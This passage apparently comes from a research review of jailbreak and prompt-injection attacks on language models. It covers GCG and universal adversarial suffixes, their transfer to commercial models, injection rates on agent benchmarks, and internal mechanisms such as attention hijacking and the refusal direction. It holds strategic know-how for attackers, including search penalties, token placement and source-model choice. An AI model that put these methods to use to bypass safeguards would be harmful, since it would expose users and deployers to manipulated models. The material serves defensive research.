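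The first experiment used a separate search for each of the 949 pairs of user task and attacker goal in AgentDojo. The resulting suffixes succeeded on 58.0% of the pairs with Gemini-2.5-Flash and 11.5% with GPT-5-nano, compared with 23.6% and 1.6% for the best handwritten attacks.

Two later tests reused strings made on GPT-5-nano for five banking tasks, without further search. One kept a single attacker goal and varied the user's task over all 16 banking tasks. The other used eight pairs of user task and attacker goal from all four domains, so the goal and the surroundings changed as well.

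| Target model | One goal, 16 banking tasks | Eight pairs from four domains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | – | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9% | 20.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.7% | 55.8% |

The strings did better in the second test on every model that appears in both, even though that test seems harder. The most likely reason is that the tests contain different goals. A single goal that a model rarely carries out would lower a whole entry in the first column. The table therefore can't show how much less often a string succeeds when the goal changes.

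GPT-5-nano is the only model in the table that was also used to make the strings, so its row comes closest to isolating the effect of changing the task. The reused strings succeeded 10.0% of the time, close to the 11.5% for strings made for each pair. However, the reuse test had only eight pairs, the result varied by about seven points between repetitions, and Chen and colleagues had picked the five source tasks because attacks on them worked best.

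Reusing a string across domains also interfered with the user's own task. GPT-4o-mini completed 37.5% of user tasks in the cross-domain test, down from 75.0%, whereas agents attacked with one fixed goal completed about as many as they did without an attack. An injection is easier to notice when it makes the agent fail at the user's task, so the attack success rate alone overstates how useful such a string would be to an attacker.

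RL-Hammer, the comparison method in these tests, uses 114 banking tasks to train a model to write attacks. On GPT-5-nano it had a success rate of 25.0%, higher than that of the reused strings. It succeeded only on the two banking pairs, not on the six from other domains. As with universal TAP on GPT-5, success on new tasks within a familiar domain was a poor predictor of success outside it.

### One suffix for many documents

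*FlipJev* also compares the two kinds of attack on a simpler problem. Its target, Jev, is a commercial model that answers a developer's fixed question about a document with a probability for each possible answer. The attacker can add a short suffix to the document but can't change the question. The search makes random word-level changes to a suffix and keeps the versions that most raise the probability of the wrong answer. For a universal suffix, the search averages that probability over ten training documents.

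Across nine datasets, the universal suffixes changed the answer on 43% of held-out documents, and separate searches for each document succeeded on 32% of their targets. The totals conceal large differences between datasets:

| Documents | Search for each document | Universal suffix, held-out documents |
|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 65% | 57% |
| News | 30% | 10% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 5% | 63% |
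| Community questions and answers | 45% | 33% |
| Patent abstracts | 30% | 67% |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 40% | 10% |
| Online forum posts | 55% | 42% |
| Court decisions | 15% | 57% |
| Full scientific papers | 5% | 50% |

The universal suffix did better on four of the nine datasets, by 37 to 58 points, and worse on the other five, by 8 to 30 points. Each rate comes from 20 to 30 documents, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

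Each per-document search could make 2,000 queries, while a universal search could make up to 50,000, because it could try 5,000 candidate suffixes and scored each on ten documents. All nine universal searches tried more than 2,000 candidates, the point at which a per-document search had to stop. Most of the per-document successes came after 1,000 queries, and the success rate was still rising at 2,000, so a higher limit would have narrowed the gap.

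The total number of queries was similar, though. The nine universal searches used about 330,000 queries between them, and the 180 per-document searches could use at most 360,000. The universal suffixes then needed no further search queries for another document, while the per-document method would need a new search.

The measures of success also differed slightly. A per-document suffix counted as successful if it changed the answer in at least two of three repeat queries, while a universal suffix had to change it in at least six of ten. When *FlipJev* retested the 58 successful per-document suffixes with ten fresh queries each, 50 still worked at least six times. Counting only those 50 would lower the per-document rate from 32% to 28%.

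One universal suffix changed the answer on 19 of 30 held-out encyclopedia entries, while separate searches for each entry succeeded on only one of 20. Suffixes that work on most such entries therefore exist, but a search on a single entry can fail to find them. An attacker who tried the universal suffix first would have done much better than one who searched anew each time.

In a related test, Jev judged whether logs of an agent's actions were safe. The attacker could write only in text the agent had received from outside, such as an email. On one benchmark, the universal suffix made Jev accept 9 of 30 unsafe logs, compared with 3 of 20 for separate searches. On the other benchmark, each attack succeeded only once.

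In all these tests the attacker knew the developer's question. *FlipJev* then tried each universal suffix on the other eight datasets, which changed both the documents and the question. The average success rate was 18%, compared with 43% on the suffixes' own datasets. But the suffix made on full scientific papers changed 90% to 100% of the answers on five other datasets, despite changing only 50% on its own. Because this is the best of nine suffixes, an attacker who couldn't test them in advance should expect a rate closer to the average.

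These suffixes don't seem to work by giving Jev an order. Common injections that told it what to answer changed no correct answers in 10,240 tests. The optimized suffixes depended on particular words in a particular order, and shuffling the words eliminated the effect. Warning Jev to treat the document as untrusted and ignore instructions inside it also didn't protect it reliably. The warning cut the number of changed answers from 42 to 7 on four datasets but raised it from 80 to 148 out of 150 on the other five. *FlipJev* traces the increase to words in the warning that happened to complete the pattern in the suffixes.

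## Experiments on transfer from one model to another

GCG can't run on most commercial chatbots, because their developers don't release the weights and gradients it needs. An attacker can instead make a suffix on an open model and try it on the closed one. Since 2023, researchers have measured transfer ranging from none to near-perfect, depending heavily on which two models they paired and how many suffixes they tried on each request.

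### The 2023 result on commercial models

Zou and colleagues made three universal suffixes for their transfer test, all with the same 25 requests. They made two by running the search on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, with different random seeds. For the third they added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then tried the suffixes on 388 new requests against five commercial models:

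| Text after the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| The three suffixes joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
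| Any of these four strings | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row is for an ensemble, which counts as successful if any of the four strings works on a request. On GPT-3.5 the ensemble succeeded on 86.6% of requests, while the best of the short suffixes succeeded on 47.4%. Most of the difference comes from the joined string, which is also a single fixed suffix and reached 79.6% on its own. But joining the suffixes lowered the success rate on GPT-4, which often failed to parse the long string and responded with a clarifying question.

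The PaLM-2 rates aren't comparable with the others, because Zou and colleagues sampled eight answers to each request and counted the attack as a success if any of them was harmful. If every answer had the same independent chance of being harmful, a rate of 36.1% would correspond to about 5% per answer.

Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's responses, which may explain why suffixes made on Vicuna worked so well on GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues point out that attacks on image classifiers transfer much better between a model and one distilled from it (trained to imitate its outputs) than between independent models. They proposed testing this explanation by distilling Claude and GPT-4 in the same way. In a similar experiment of theirs, suffixes made on Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had the highest average success rate on a group of black-box models, but that average doesn't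 show whether the gain was on Claude itself.

Zou and colleagues also found that a long search can hurt transfer. In their run on four source models, the success rate on black-box models rose in the first half of the search and then began to fall, while the loss levelled off. They suggest that the suffix overfitted to the source models. The experiment on Mistral-7B that stopped searches at different points showed no such decline on other requests, so overfitting to a model may be a bigger problem than overfitting to a prompt.

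### Thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues repeated the 2023 method with the same three groups of source models and made three suffixes for each group. They tried the suffixes on 13 open models with the same 25 requests used in the search, so they tested transfer to new models but not to new prompts.

The suffixes transferred to some extent to MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, but hardly at all to the six models trained with preference optimization, which came from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. On three of those six, the suffixes didn't increase harmful answers on average. They also failed on OpenChat-3.5, which hadn't had preference training for safety.

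Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. Since GPT-3.5 also had preference training, such training can't fully explain which models resist the suffixes. Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's responses would explain why the suffixes still transfer to GPT-3.5.

They next ran the search on the six preference-trained models, individually and in three pairs. None of these nine sources produced suffixes that transferred consistently. Suffixes made on either Llama-2-7B-Chat or the 13B version didn't work reliably on the other.

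The failure within the Llama 2 family is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of these suffixes hardly worked on their source model and so had little effect to transfer. The three made on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only four percentage points. Two of them got no harmful answers, so the third must have worked on about three of the 25 requests. Meade and colleagues conclude that GCG doesn't reliably find suffixes that transfer to most other models, but they don't claim that no such suffixes exist.

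Models with only supervised fine-tuning were much easier to attack. Meade and colleagues made one by training the base version of Llama-2-7B on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. It refused plain harmful requests almost as consistently as the chat model, but GCG reached a high success rate against it within the first few steps. Training on the chat model's answers evidently didn't reproduce its resistance to suffixes.

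On four fine-tuned models, suffixes made with 25 AdvBench requests worked better on 25 new requests than on the original ones. They also worked on requests for hate speech and questions about controversial topics, though less well on a set of requests from an Anthropic dataset. Meade and colleagues caution that all the requests were of similar length.

### From Llama-3 to the frontier models of 2024 and 2025

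Huang and colleagues improved transfer by making many suffixes, each for one request on one model, and keeping the best. This raised the best transfer rates on Vicuna and two Mistral models from 22–54% to 82–94%. Transfer to Llama-2 and Llama-3 remained low.

For the commercial models, they used Llama-3-8B as the source. They picked the best of 50 strings on one set of requests and tried it once on each of 50 new requests:

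| Search method | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| GCG with a refusal penalty | 86% | 30% | 22% | 22% |
| AutoDAN-Liu | 72% | 14% | 60% | 56% |
| AutoDAN-Liu with a refusal penalty | 90% | 52% | 86% | 76% |

Ordinary GCG suffixes hardly transferred to any model newer than GPT-3.5. When Huang and colleagues tried all 50 suffixes on every request, the success rate rose to 70% on GPT-3.5-Turbo but stayed at 2%, or one of the 50 requests, on GPT-4o.

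With the penalty on the source model's refusal signal, the GCG suffix worked on 11 of the 50 requests to GPT-4o, compared with one without the penalty. This is good evidence that plain GCG had missed suffixes that would transfer.

The highest rates come from AutoDAN-Liu, which starts from a jailbreak prompt written by a person. Its best string worked on 56% of requests to GPT-4o even without the refusal penalty. The 76% rate is therefore evidence that a partly handwritten prompt can transfer well, and the 22% rate is a better estimate for a suffix found entirely by automated search.

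The same approach worked on reasoning models, which generate intermediate reasoning before they answer. The best string succeeded on 48% of requests to o1-preview, 66% to o3-mini and 90% to DeepSeek's reasoning model. On HarmBench, which wasn't used to make or choose the strings, the rates fell to 56% for GPT-4o and 43% for o1-mini. OpenAI's system appeared to reject some prompts before they reached o1, so the o1 rates include that filter's effect.

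A good universal string matters most to an attacker with one try. On o3-mini, a single string from AutoDAN-Liu with the refusal penalty succeeded on 66% of requests, compared with 40% for SCAV, a rival method. When the attacker could try 50 strings on each request, the rates were 78% for AutoDAN-Liu with the penalty and 80% for SCAV.

### Prompt injections inside and outside the Qwen family

Hofer and colleagues took GCG injections made on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models without any further search:

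| Target model | Single-task | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5 | under 2% | under 2% |
| GPT-5-mini | under 2% | under 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The universal injections did worse than the single-task ones on the source model but better on Qwen3-32B. They kept about three quarters of their success rate there, while the single-task injections kept about two fifths. This could be because an injection made for many tasks relies less on details of one model's behavior, though the experiment didn't test that.

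Hofer and colleagues wanted to study the transfer of injections that worked, so they used only 20 of their 80 task pairs, with searches that had already had some success on Qwen3-4B. This selection put the source rates well above the 23.0% and 24.1% for all 80 pairs.

Leaving out the complete failures can also explain why single-task injections look so much better on the source model. If the 20 pairs are typical of cases with any success, single-task injections had some success in about 38% of all cases (23.0 divided by 61.3) and universal ones in about 51%. Universal injections worked in more cases but less reliably in each, so removing the failures raises their average by less.

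The selection also makes the drop between models look larger than it is. Some injections were probably selected because of chance successes on Qwen3-4B, and they would have done worse in a second test on the same model. Selection didn't inflate the rates on the other models in this way, so the universal attack's lead on Qwen3-32B is the more informative comparison, although it depends on only four universal injections.

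Model family seems to matter more than size, since the injections kept much of their effect on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters but lost nearly all of it on GPT-5-mini. However, the low success rates on GPT-5 are partly due to how hard it is to attack. Even TAP, which searched directly on GPT-5, succeeded less than 5% of the time, so transferred injections could not be expected to do much better.

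Gemini 2.5 Flash is easier to attack, but the success rates of reused suffixes against it differed widely between Chen and colleagues' two tests, probably because the attacker's goals differed. A single transfer rate between two models can therefore be misleading unless the goals are the same.

### Similar internal representations

One explanation for the family pattern is that related models represent requests in similar ways, so a string that disrupts one disrupts the other. Wertheizer and colleagues tested this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similarly two models arrange the same set of prompts. For each model, it builds a table $K$ of how similar the activations are for every pair of prompts. It then centres the tables and compares them:

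$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K_1, K_2)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K_1, K_1)\,\text{HSIC}(K_2, K_2)}}$$

HSIC measures how closely the entries of two tables vary together, so CKA is much like a correlation between tables. It is close to 1 when the same prompts have similar activations in both models and close to 0 when the two models' patterns of similarity are unrelated. The models don't need to have the same number of activations.

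Wertheizer and colleagues used CKA on harmful prompts to measure the similarity of 13 models from three families, and compared it with how well per-prompt GCG suffixes transferred between them. The rank correlation was 0.91 for pairs from the same family and −0.34 for pairs from different families, so transfer tended to rise with similarity within families but fall slightly across them. Three other measures of similarity gave the same pattern, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 within families and −0.30 to −0.69 across them.

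The negative correlations weaken the claim that shared representations govern transfer in general. An attacker with an open model usually wants to attack a model from another family, and between families, greater similarity didn't predict more transfer.

The correlation of 0.91 has another possible explanation. In the paper's main evaluation, suffixes from other models succeeded on 34% of requests to undefended Mistral-7B, but on 1% to 6% of requests to the other four targets. If Mistral models are unusually similar to one another and unusually easy to attack, combining pairs from all three families would produce a strong correlation even if similarity had no effect within any family. The pairs also aren't independent, because each of the 13 models appears in 12 of them, and Wertheizer and colleagues' analysis excluded models they considered outliers.

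The defence by Wertheizer and colleagues is a more direct test, because it changes the representations. It trains a model so that its activations on harmful prompts become less similar to those of another model, and reduced transfer to Mistral from 36% to about 1%. But the training has other objectives, including one that moves the activations towards refusal. When they removed the similarity objective, no transferred attack succeeded, even though CKA on harmful prompts stayed at 0.58, compared with 0.28 for the full defence.

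Reducing similarity is therefore not necessary to stop transfer. Its main benefit in this test was limiting unnecessary refusals, which rose by 32 percentage points without it and 4 with it. The paper also reports that the similarity objective alone stops nearly all attacks, but at a strength that damages ordinary answers.

### Shared training and attacks on the input

Similar representations may result from shared training. Wertheizer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zeyu Michael Li and others, which found that overlap in training data increases both similarity and transfer. This fits Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and could also apply to the Qwen family.

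Gupta and colleagues found signs of the same effect in 16 vision-language models, each of which combines an image encoder with a pretrained language model. They made text suffixes on two models at a time and tried them on the other 14, without images. A single suffix could succeed on anywhere from 0% to 100% of requests, depending on the target. Transfer seemed stronger when the source and target had the same underlying language model, while a shared image encoder made little or no difference.

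Some algebra shows why, in Gupta and colleagues' example of two networks that compute the same function, changes to the input transfer and changes to the activations generally don't. Suppose the first network computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation of input $x$ and $w$ turns that representation into an output. A second network can compute the same function with the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the output weights $Q^{T}w$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix. Adding $\delta$ to the input, or $r$ to the representation, changes the second network's output to

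$$Q^{T}w \cdot Q^{-1}\phi(x+\delta) = w \cdot \phi(x+\delta), \qquad Q^{T}w \cdot \left(Q^{-1}\phi(x) + r\right) = f(x) + w \cdot Qr$$

$Q$ cancels out of the first expression but not the second, where the attack adds $w \cdot Qr$ instead of the $w \cdot r$ it added on the first network.

Gupta and colleagues tested this in language models by optimizing soft prompts, which are vectors placed before the request that needn't correspond to any words. They used eight models in three groups, with the models in each group taking vectors of the same size. Over five runs, soft prompts optimized on one model rarely increased harmful answers from another. For text attacks, they used the 2023 GCG results instead of running GCG on the same eight models, so the comparison involves different models as well as different types of attack.

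The argument doesn't explain why a suffix succeeds on some models and fails on others. Real models may behave alike on ordinary text and still differ on the odd strings that GCG finds, because their training data probably contained little text like that.

### Where the string goes

A suffix may also fail on another model because chat templates put different markers between the user's message and the model's reply. A suffix that comes just before the reply on one model may be a few tokens further from it on another.

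Hofer and colleagues tested how the position of 30 optimized tokens affected injections against Qwen3-4B in AgentDojo's office domain. The injections succeeded about 14% of the time with half the tokens before the attacker's goal and half after it, about 8% with all of them before it, and about 3% with all of them after it. A search limited to suffixes could therefore miss much stronger attacks. Hofer and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison on other target models, so their results don't show whether position also affects transfer.

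Where an agent finds the text can matter even more. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested readable injections on copies of popular websites. On a copy of LinkedIn, injections in a profile's "About" section succeeded 52% to 59% of the time, compared with 1% to 4% for those in a random post. These rates combine three open models. If two models were tested with an injection in different places, the change of place could easily hide the effect of changing the model.

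### From stronger models to weaker ones

Korgul and colleagues also measured how often an injection that worked on one model worked on others. They combined 18 ordinary web tasks with 35 injection templates and tested all 630 combinations on six models. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link. The templates used persuasion techniques and known jailbreak methods, and were not adapted to a particular model through search.

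Korgul and colleagues found that 88.8% of the injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on DeepSeek-R1, but only 26.0% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 also worked on GPT-5. They conclude that an attacker should develop injections against the most robust model and expect them to work on weaker ones.

Of the 630 injections, 80 worked on GPT-5, 273 worked on DeepSeek-R1, and 71 worked on both. So 88.8% of the injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on DeepSeek-R1, and 26.0% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 also worked on GPT-5. Any two models with such different totals would have uneven transfer rates, even if their failures were unrelated.

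The overlap is still larger than expected by chance. If the two models had failed independently, about 35 injections would have worked on both. The actual number was 71, close to the maximum of 80, so most of the injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on DeepSeek-R1.

This overlap may reflect the websites as much as the models. Buttons accounted for 77 of the 80 successes against GPT-5, and they did far better than links in a direct comparison on three other models. If some combinations were easy for every model, successes would overlap even between models that had little in common internally.

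Llama 4 Maverick is another reason to be careful about equating few successful attacks with robustness. It fell for only 17% of the injections, but it also completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks, so it may have avoided some attacks through lack of skill. The injections that did work on it worked on other models 70% of the time on average, compared with 39% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

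Searching for a suffix on the strongest model can be a poor strategy because the search may find nothing. Huang and colleagues tested a string made on ordinary Llama-3 against a version that other researchers had hardened against jailbreaks. It succeeded on 25% of HarmBench requests, compared with 2.5% for GCG run directly on the hardened model. The transferred string came from AutoDAN-Liu with the refusal penalty, so the difference in method explains some of the gap. Even so, an easier model from the same family can be a useful place to search.

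### More source models and wider searches

The evidence is mixed on whether suffixes transfer better when the search uses several models at once, which should favour strings that don't depend on one model's quirks. In the 2023 test, the suffix made on both Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded 37.6% of the time on Claude 1, against 2.6% for the better suffix made on Vicuna alone, but on GPT-4 it did worse, at 29.1% against 34.5%. Only one suffix was made on all four source models, so the random seed could account for either difference. Suffixes that Meade and colleagues made on pairs of preference-trained models didn't transfer consistently either. In a test on image classifiers, Gupta and colleagues varied the number of source models from one to seven and found no apparent effect on transfer.

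An attacker can also fine-tune the source model to make it more like the target before starting the search. Huang and colleagues describe a 2023 method, LoFT, that does this. Resemblance between the models is also the explanation given for Vicuna's success on GPT-3.5, but with LoFT the attacker creates the resemblance on purpose.

Other methods change how the attack searches for strings. Hofer and colleagues cite RAILS, a 2026 method that makes random local changes without gradients and produces attacks that transfer to closed models with different tokenizers. When they tested random proposals themselves, the share of task pairs on which at least one of four runs succeeded rose from about 50% to 67%. That test was on the source model, but a wider search gives an attacker more working strings to try on a target.

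## Studies of what universal suffixes do inside the model

Some suffixes made for a single request also work on hundreds of others, but most work on far fewer. To find out why, researchers have studied open models, where they can record and change every intermediate result. They have proposed that universal suffixes draw the model's attention away from the request, switch off a general refusal signal, or carry an ordinary feature, such as a response format, that is strong enough to override refusal.

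A language model processes text in layers. It keeps a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token, and every layer adds to this activation. Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between tokens, so a suffix can influence the reply only through attention. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head adds a weighted sum of information from earlier tokens to each token's activation, using different weights from the other heads.

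### Attention hijacking

Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes work mainly through the chat-template tokens, which come after the user's message and are the last tokens a model reads before it replies. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks on Gemma2-2B, they blocked attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time. Nearly every jailbreak failed when they blocked attention to the template tokens. Blocking it to other groups, such as the opening words of the reply, only occasionally made a jailbreak fail.

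Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether the jailbreaks failed only because the model no longer started with "Sure". When they supplied that word themselves, nearly all the attacks still failed. When they supplied a whole agreeable opening, the block still stopped more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes.

Blocking attention doesn't always bring refusals back. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) ran a similar test on prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. Blocking early attention to those words raised the refusal rate from 3% to only 24%.

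Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried the reverse. They paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same requests, then copied the attention output at the template tokens from each success into the matching failure. This patching made most of the failed attacks succeed, and copying the output at the first few tokens of the reply as well helped slightly more. The copied output combines information from the suffix and the request, so the test doesn't show that the suffix's contribution alone is enough to make an attack succeed.

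To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes, they defined a dominance score. Let $y$ be the total attention output at the last template token in one layer, and $y_T$ the part of it that comes from a group of tokens $T$, such as the suffix. The score is the share of the total that the group provides, measured in the direction of the total:

$$D_T = \frac{\langle y_T, y \rangle}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

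All the groups' scores add up to 1. If the suffix contributes $(3, 0)$ and everything else contributes $(1, 0)$, the suffix's score is 0.75.

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with random text, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and handwritten commands to comply. In the upper half of the layers, the GCG suffixes had scores more than 1.5 times as high as the other texts, and successful ones almost eliminated the request's contribution. The researchers call this hijacking.

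*Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) reports a related shift in somewhat larger models. The study ran GCG on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and compared the attention on the harmful request with its level when there was no suffix. On Gemma2-9B, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to 0.3 at the end. Any added text takes up some attention, which explains the starting value, but most of the drop came from the search. Jailbreaks made with AutoDAN and jailbreaks that put many example conversations before the request showed the same pattern. The study did not compare more universal suffixes with less universal ones.

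### How well hijacking predicts universality

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared the universality score of each of 350 suffixes on Gemma2-2B with its hijacking strength, their term for the suffix's dominance score averaged over a set of harmful instructions. The two were unrelated in the first and last layers and most closely related in layers 18 to 21. In layer 20, the rank correlation was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the highest correlation was 0.62, but that estimate comes from only 100 suffixes and has a wider interval (0.46 to 0.74).

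A rank correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30% of the variation in the suffixes' universality ranks. If the two measures were jointly normal, the suffix with the higher hijacking strength in a random pair would also be the more universal one about 69% of the time. The most universal suffixes all had very high hijacking strength, so strong hijacking may be necessary but not sufficient for a suffix to be very universal.

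More universal suffixes still had higher hijacking strength when Ben-Tov and colleagues analyzed only attempts that the model refused. This suggests that the correlation doesn't only reflect what happens inside the model when a jailbreak succeeds. The trend also held when they measured strength on a single random instruction.

Some of the unexplained variation may come from differences in the information the suffix adds. The dominance score measures only the size of the suffix's contribution to the attention output, so a suffix could score highly while adding information that does nothing to prevent a refusal.

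### Strengthening and suppressing hijacking

If hijacking makes suffixes more universal, a search that encourages it should find more universal suffixes. Ben-Tov and colleagues added a term to GCG's objective that favours attention from the suffix to the template tokens. They still optimized each suffix on one request, using the same ten requests as in their comparison with joint optimization:

| Model | Average universality, ordinary GCG | Average universality, hijacking encouraged |
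|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 11.2% | 20.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% |

The gains on Gemma2 and Llama-3.1 are large, but the gain on Qwen2.5 is about the size of the reported uncertainty. On Llama-3.1, 63% of the new suffixes were more universal than one optimized on all ten requests together, compared with 37.5% of the ordinary ones.

This is better evidence of causation than the correlation is, although the extra term may also help the search in some other way. Starting an ordinary GCG search from a handwritten jailbreak, without changing the objective, also increased hijacking and mostly produced similar gains in universality. But the handwritten text could have helped for reasons unrelated to hijacking.

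Hijacking strength also rose as ordinary GCG searches went on. This is some evidence against the suggestion by Wertheizer and colleagues that long searches make suffixes less universal.

In the opposite test, Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the 1% of links from the user's message to the template tokens that had the largest attention weights. The method doesn't need to know which part of the message is the suffix. They also checked for side effects with AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older model, and MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test:

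| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in AlpacaEval win rate (points) | Change in MMLU accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | −2.2 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | −1.6 | −0.6 |

The starting rate is 60% for every model because the researchers built each test set with that share of successful attacks. The final rates mean that, of the attacks that had worked, at most 16% still worked on Gemma2, at most 27% on Qwen2.5 and at most 39% on Llama-3.1. All the suffixes came from searches on undefended models, so the test provides little evidence about attackers who search against a defended model.

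The suppression test shows that jailbreaks depend on a few strong links. It doesn't explain why some suffixes work on more requests than others, so the encouragement test is more relevant to universality.

Hu and colleagues tested a related defence that concentrates attention on fewer tokens, and it reduced attack success. They expect it to work if attention falls mostly on the request, because the model then detects the harm, and also if it falls mostly on the attacker's text, because the model then fails to identify what the user asked for. The defence's success is therefore weak evidence about how the attacks work.

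### The refusal direction

A different line of research starts from refusal itself. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) recorded activations at the template tokens for harmful and harmless instructions. They averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \text{mean activation}_{\text{harmful}} - \text{mean activation}_{\text{harmless}}$$

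This gives one candidate for each layer and template token, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best. They found a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing it from a model's activations mostly stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

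Removing the direction makes the same change for every request, so it is a kind of universal attack on a model's internals. Arditi and colleagues built the change into the models' weights and compared it with the GCG results from HarmBench:

| Model | Refusal direction removed | Multi-prompt GCG | Per-prompt GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 20.0% | 34.5% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 8.7% | 28.0% |
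| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 5.5% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 73.3% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 75.5% | 83.5% |

The universal suffixes succeeded about as often as removing the direction on all five models. On Llama-2, the per-prompt suffixes succeeded much more often than either. Universal suffixes may work mostly by suppressing refusal, while a per-prompt suffix may also use something specific to its request. Five models from two families are too few to establish this, and the similar success rates could be a coincidence.

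The Llama-2 results also depend on the system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. Removing the direction succeeded on 61% to 80% of requests without the system prompt, but when the prompt was included, something other than this one direction evidently kept the models from complying.

Arditi and colleagues also studied how a suffix affects the refusal direction by appending the same adversarial suffix to 128 harmful requests on Qwen 1.8B. The signal along that direction fell to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. In the eight attention heads that contributed most to the signal, attention moved from the request to the suffix. This connects hijacking directly to refusal, although they note that they studied only one suffix on one model.

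### Does suppressing refusal make a suffix universal?

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied far more suffixes. They made 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. For each pair they measured three quantities:

- how strong the refusal signal is for the request alone
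- how far the suffix pushes the activation away from the refusal direction
- how far the suffix moves the activation in other directions

The push was the best predictor of success on every model except Vicuna, where the strength of the request's own refusal signal was a better one. A one-standard-deviation increase in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama-3.2-1B and by 21 to 37 on the other three models. Movement in other directions had a smaller effect, raising the odds on two models and lowering them on the other two.

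Together, the three quantities and their interactions explained 69% of the variation on Qwen2.5-3B, 59% on Llama-2-7B, 50% on Vicuna-13B and 19% on Llama-3.2-1B. These figures are high, but the push is measured on the same request that the suffix is used to jailbreak, just before the model replies, and a low refusal signal at that point is nearly the same as not refusing.

Ball and colleagues also found that a suffix was only slightly more likely to work on a request if it was similar in meaning to the one the suffix was made for. Similarity explained less than 5% of the variation in success. When the analysis also included how easy each request was and how strong each suffix was, it explained between 61% and 79%. This fits the simple model from the theory of universal attacks, in which each request has a threshold, each suffix has a strength, and the match between them matters little. But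 the analysis left out each suffix's success on the request it was made for, where tailoring should help most.

These are correlations, but researchers have also intervened. Huang and colleagues penalized the refusal signal during the search for a suffix. If many requests share one refusal mechanism, a suffix that suppresses it on one request should work on others too. Their penalty tests this idea, and it made GCG suffixes found using Llama-3 far more successful on new requests to commercial models.

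The penalized suffixes also worked on hardened versions of Llama-3 and Mistral, with success rates of 74% and 90%. Huang and colleagues tested each suffix on another model, using the request it was made for. The penalty raised the success rate from 12% to 82% on Vicuna and from 8% to 90% on Mistral 0.2, but only from 0% to 8% on Llama-2.

These gains support the idea of a shared mechanism, but they combine reuse across requests with reuse across models. The penalty also made suffixes much more successful on their own requests, so part of the improvement may come from a better search.

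Ball and colleagues got a much smaller gain from a similar change. They made 2,000 suffixes for 20 requests on Llama-3.2-1B and tried each suffix on all 20 requests. Rewarding suffixes for pushing the model away from refusal raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but the two strongest settings lowered it to about 1%. Their three measures also explained least on this model, so refusal suppression may matter less there. The two studies also used different models and objectives.

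### More than one direction

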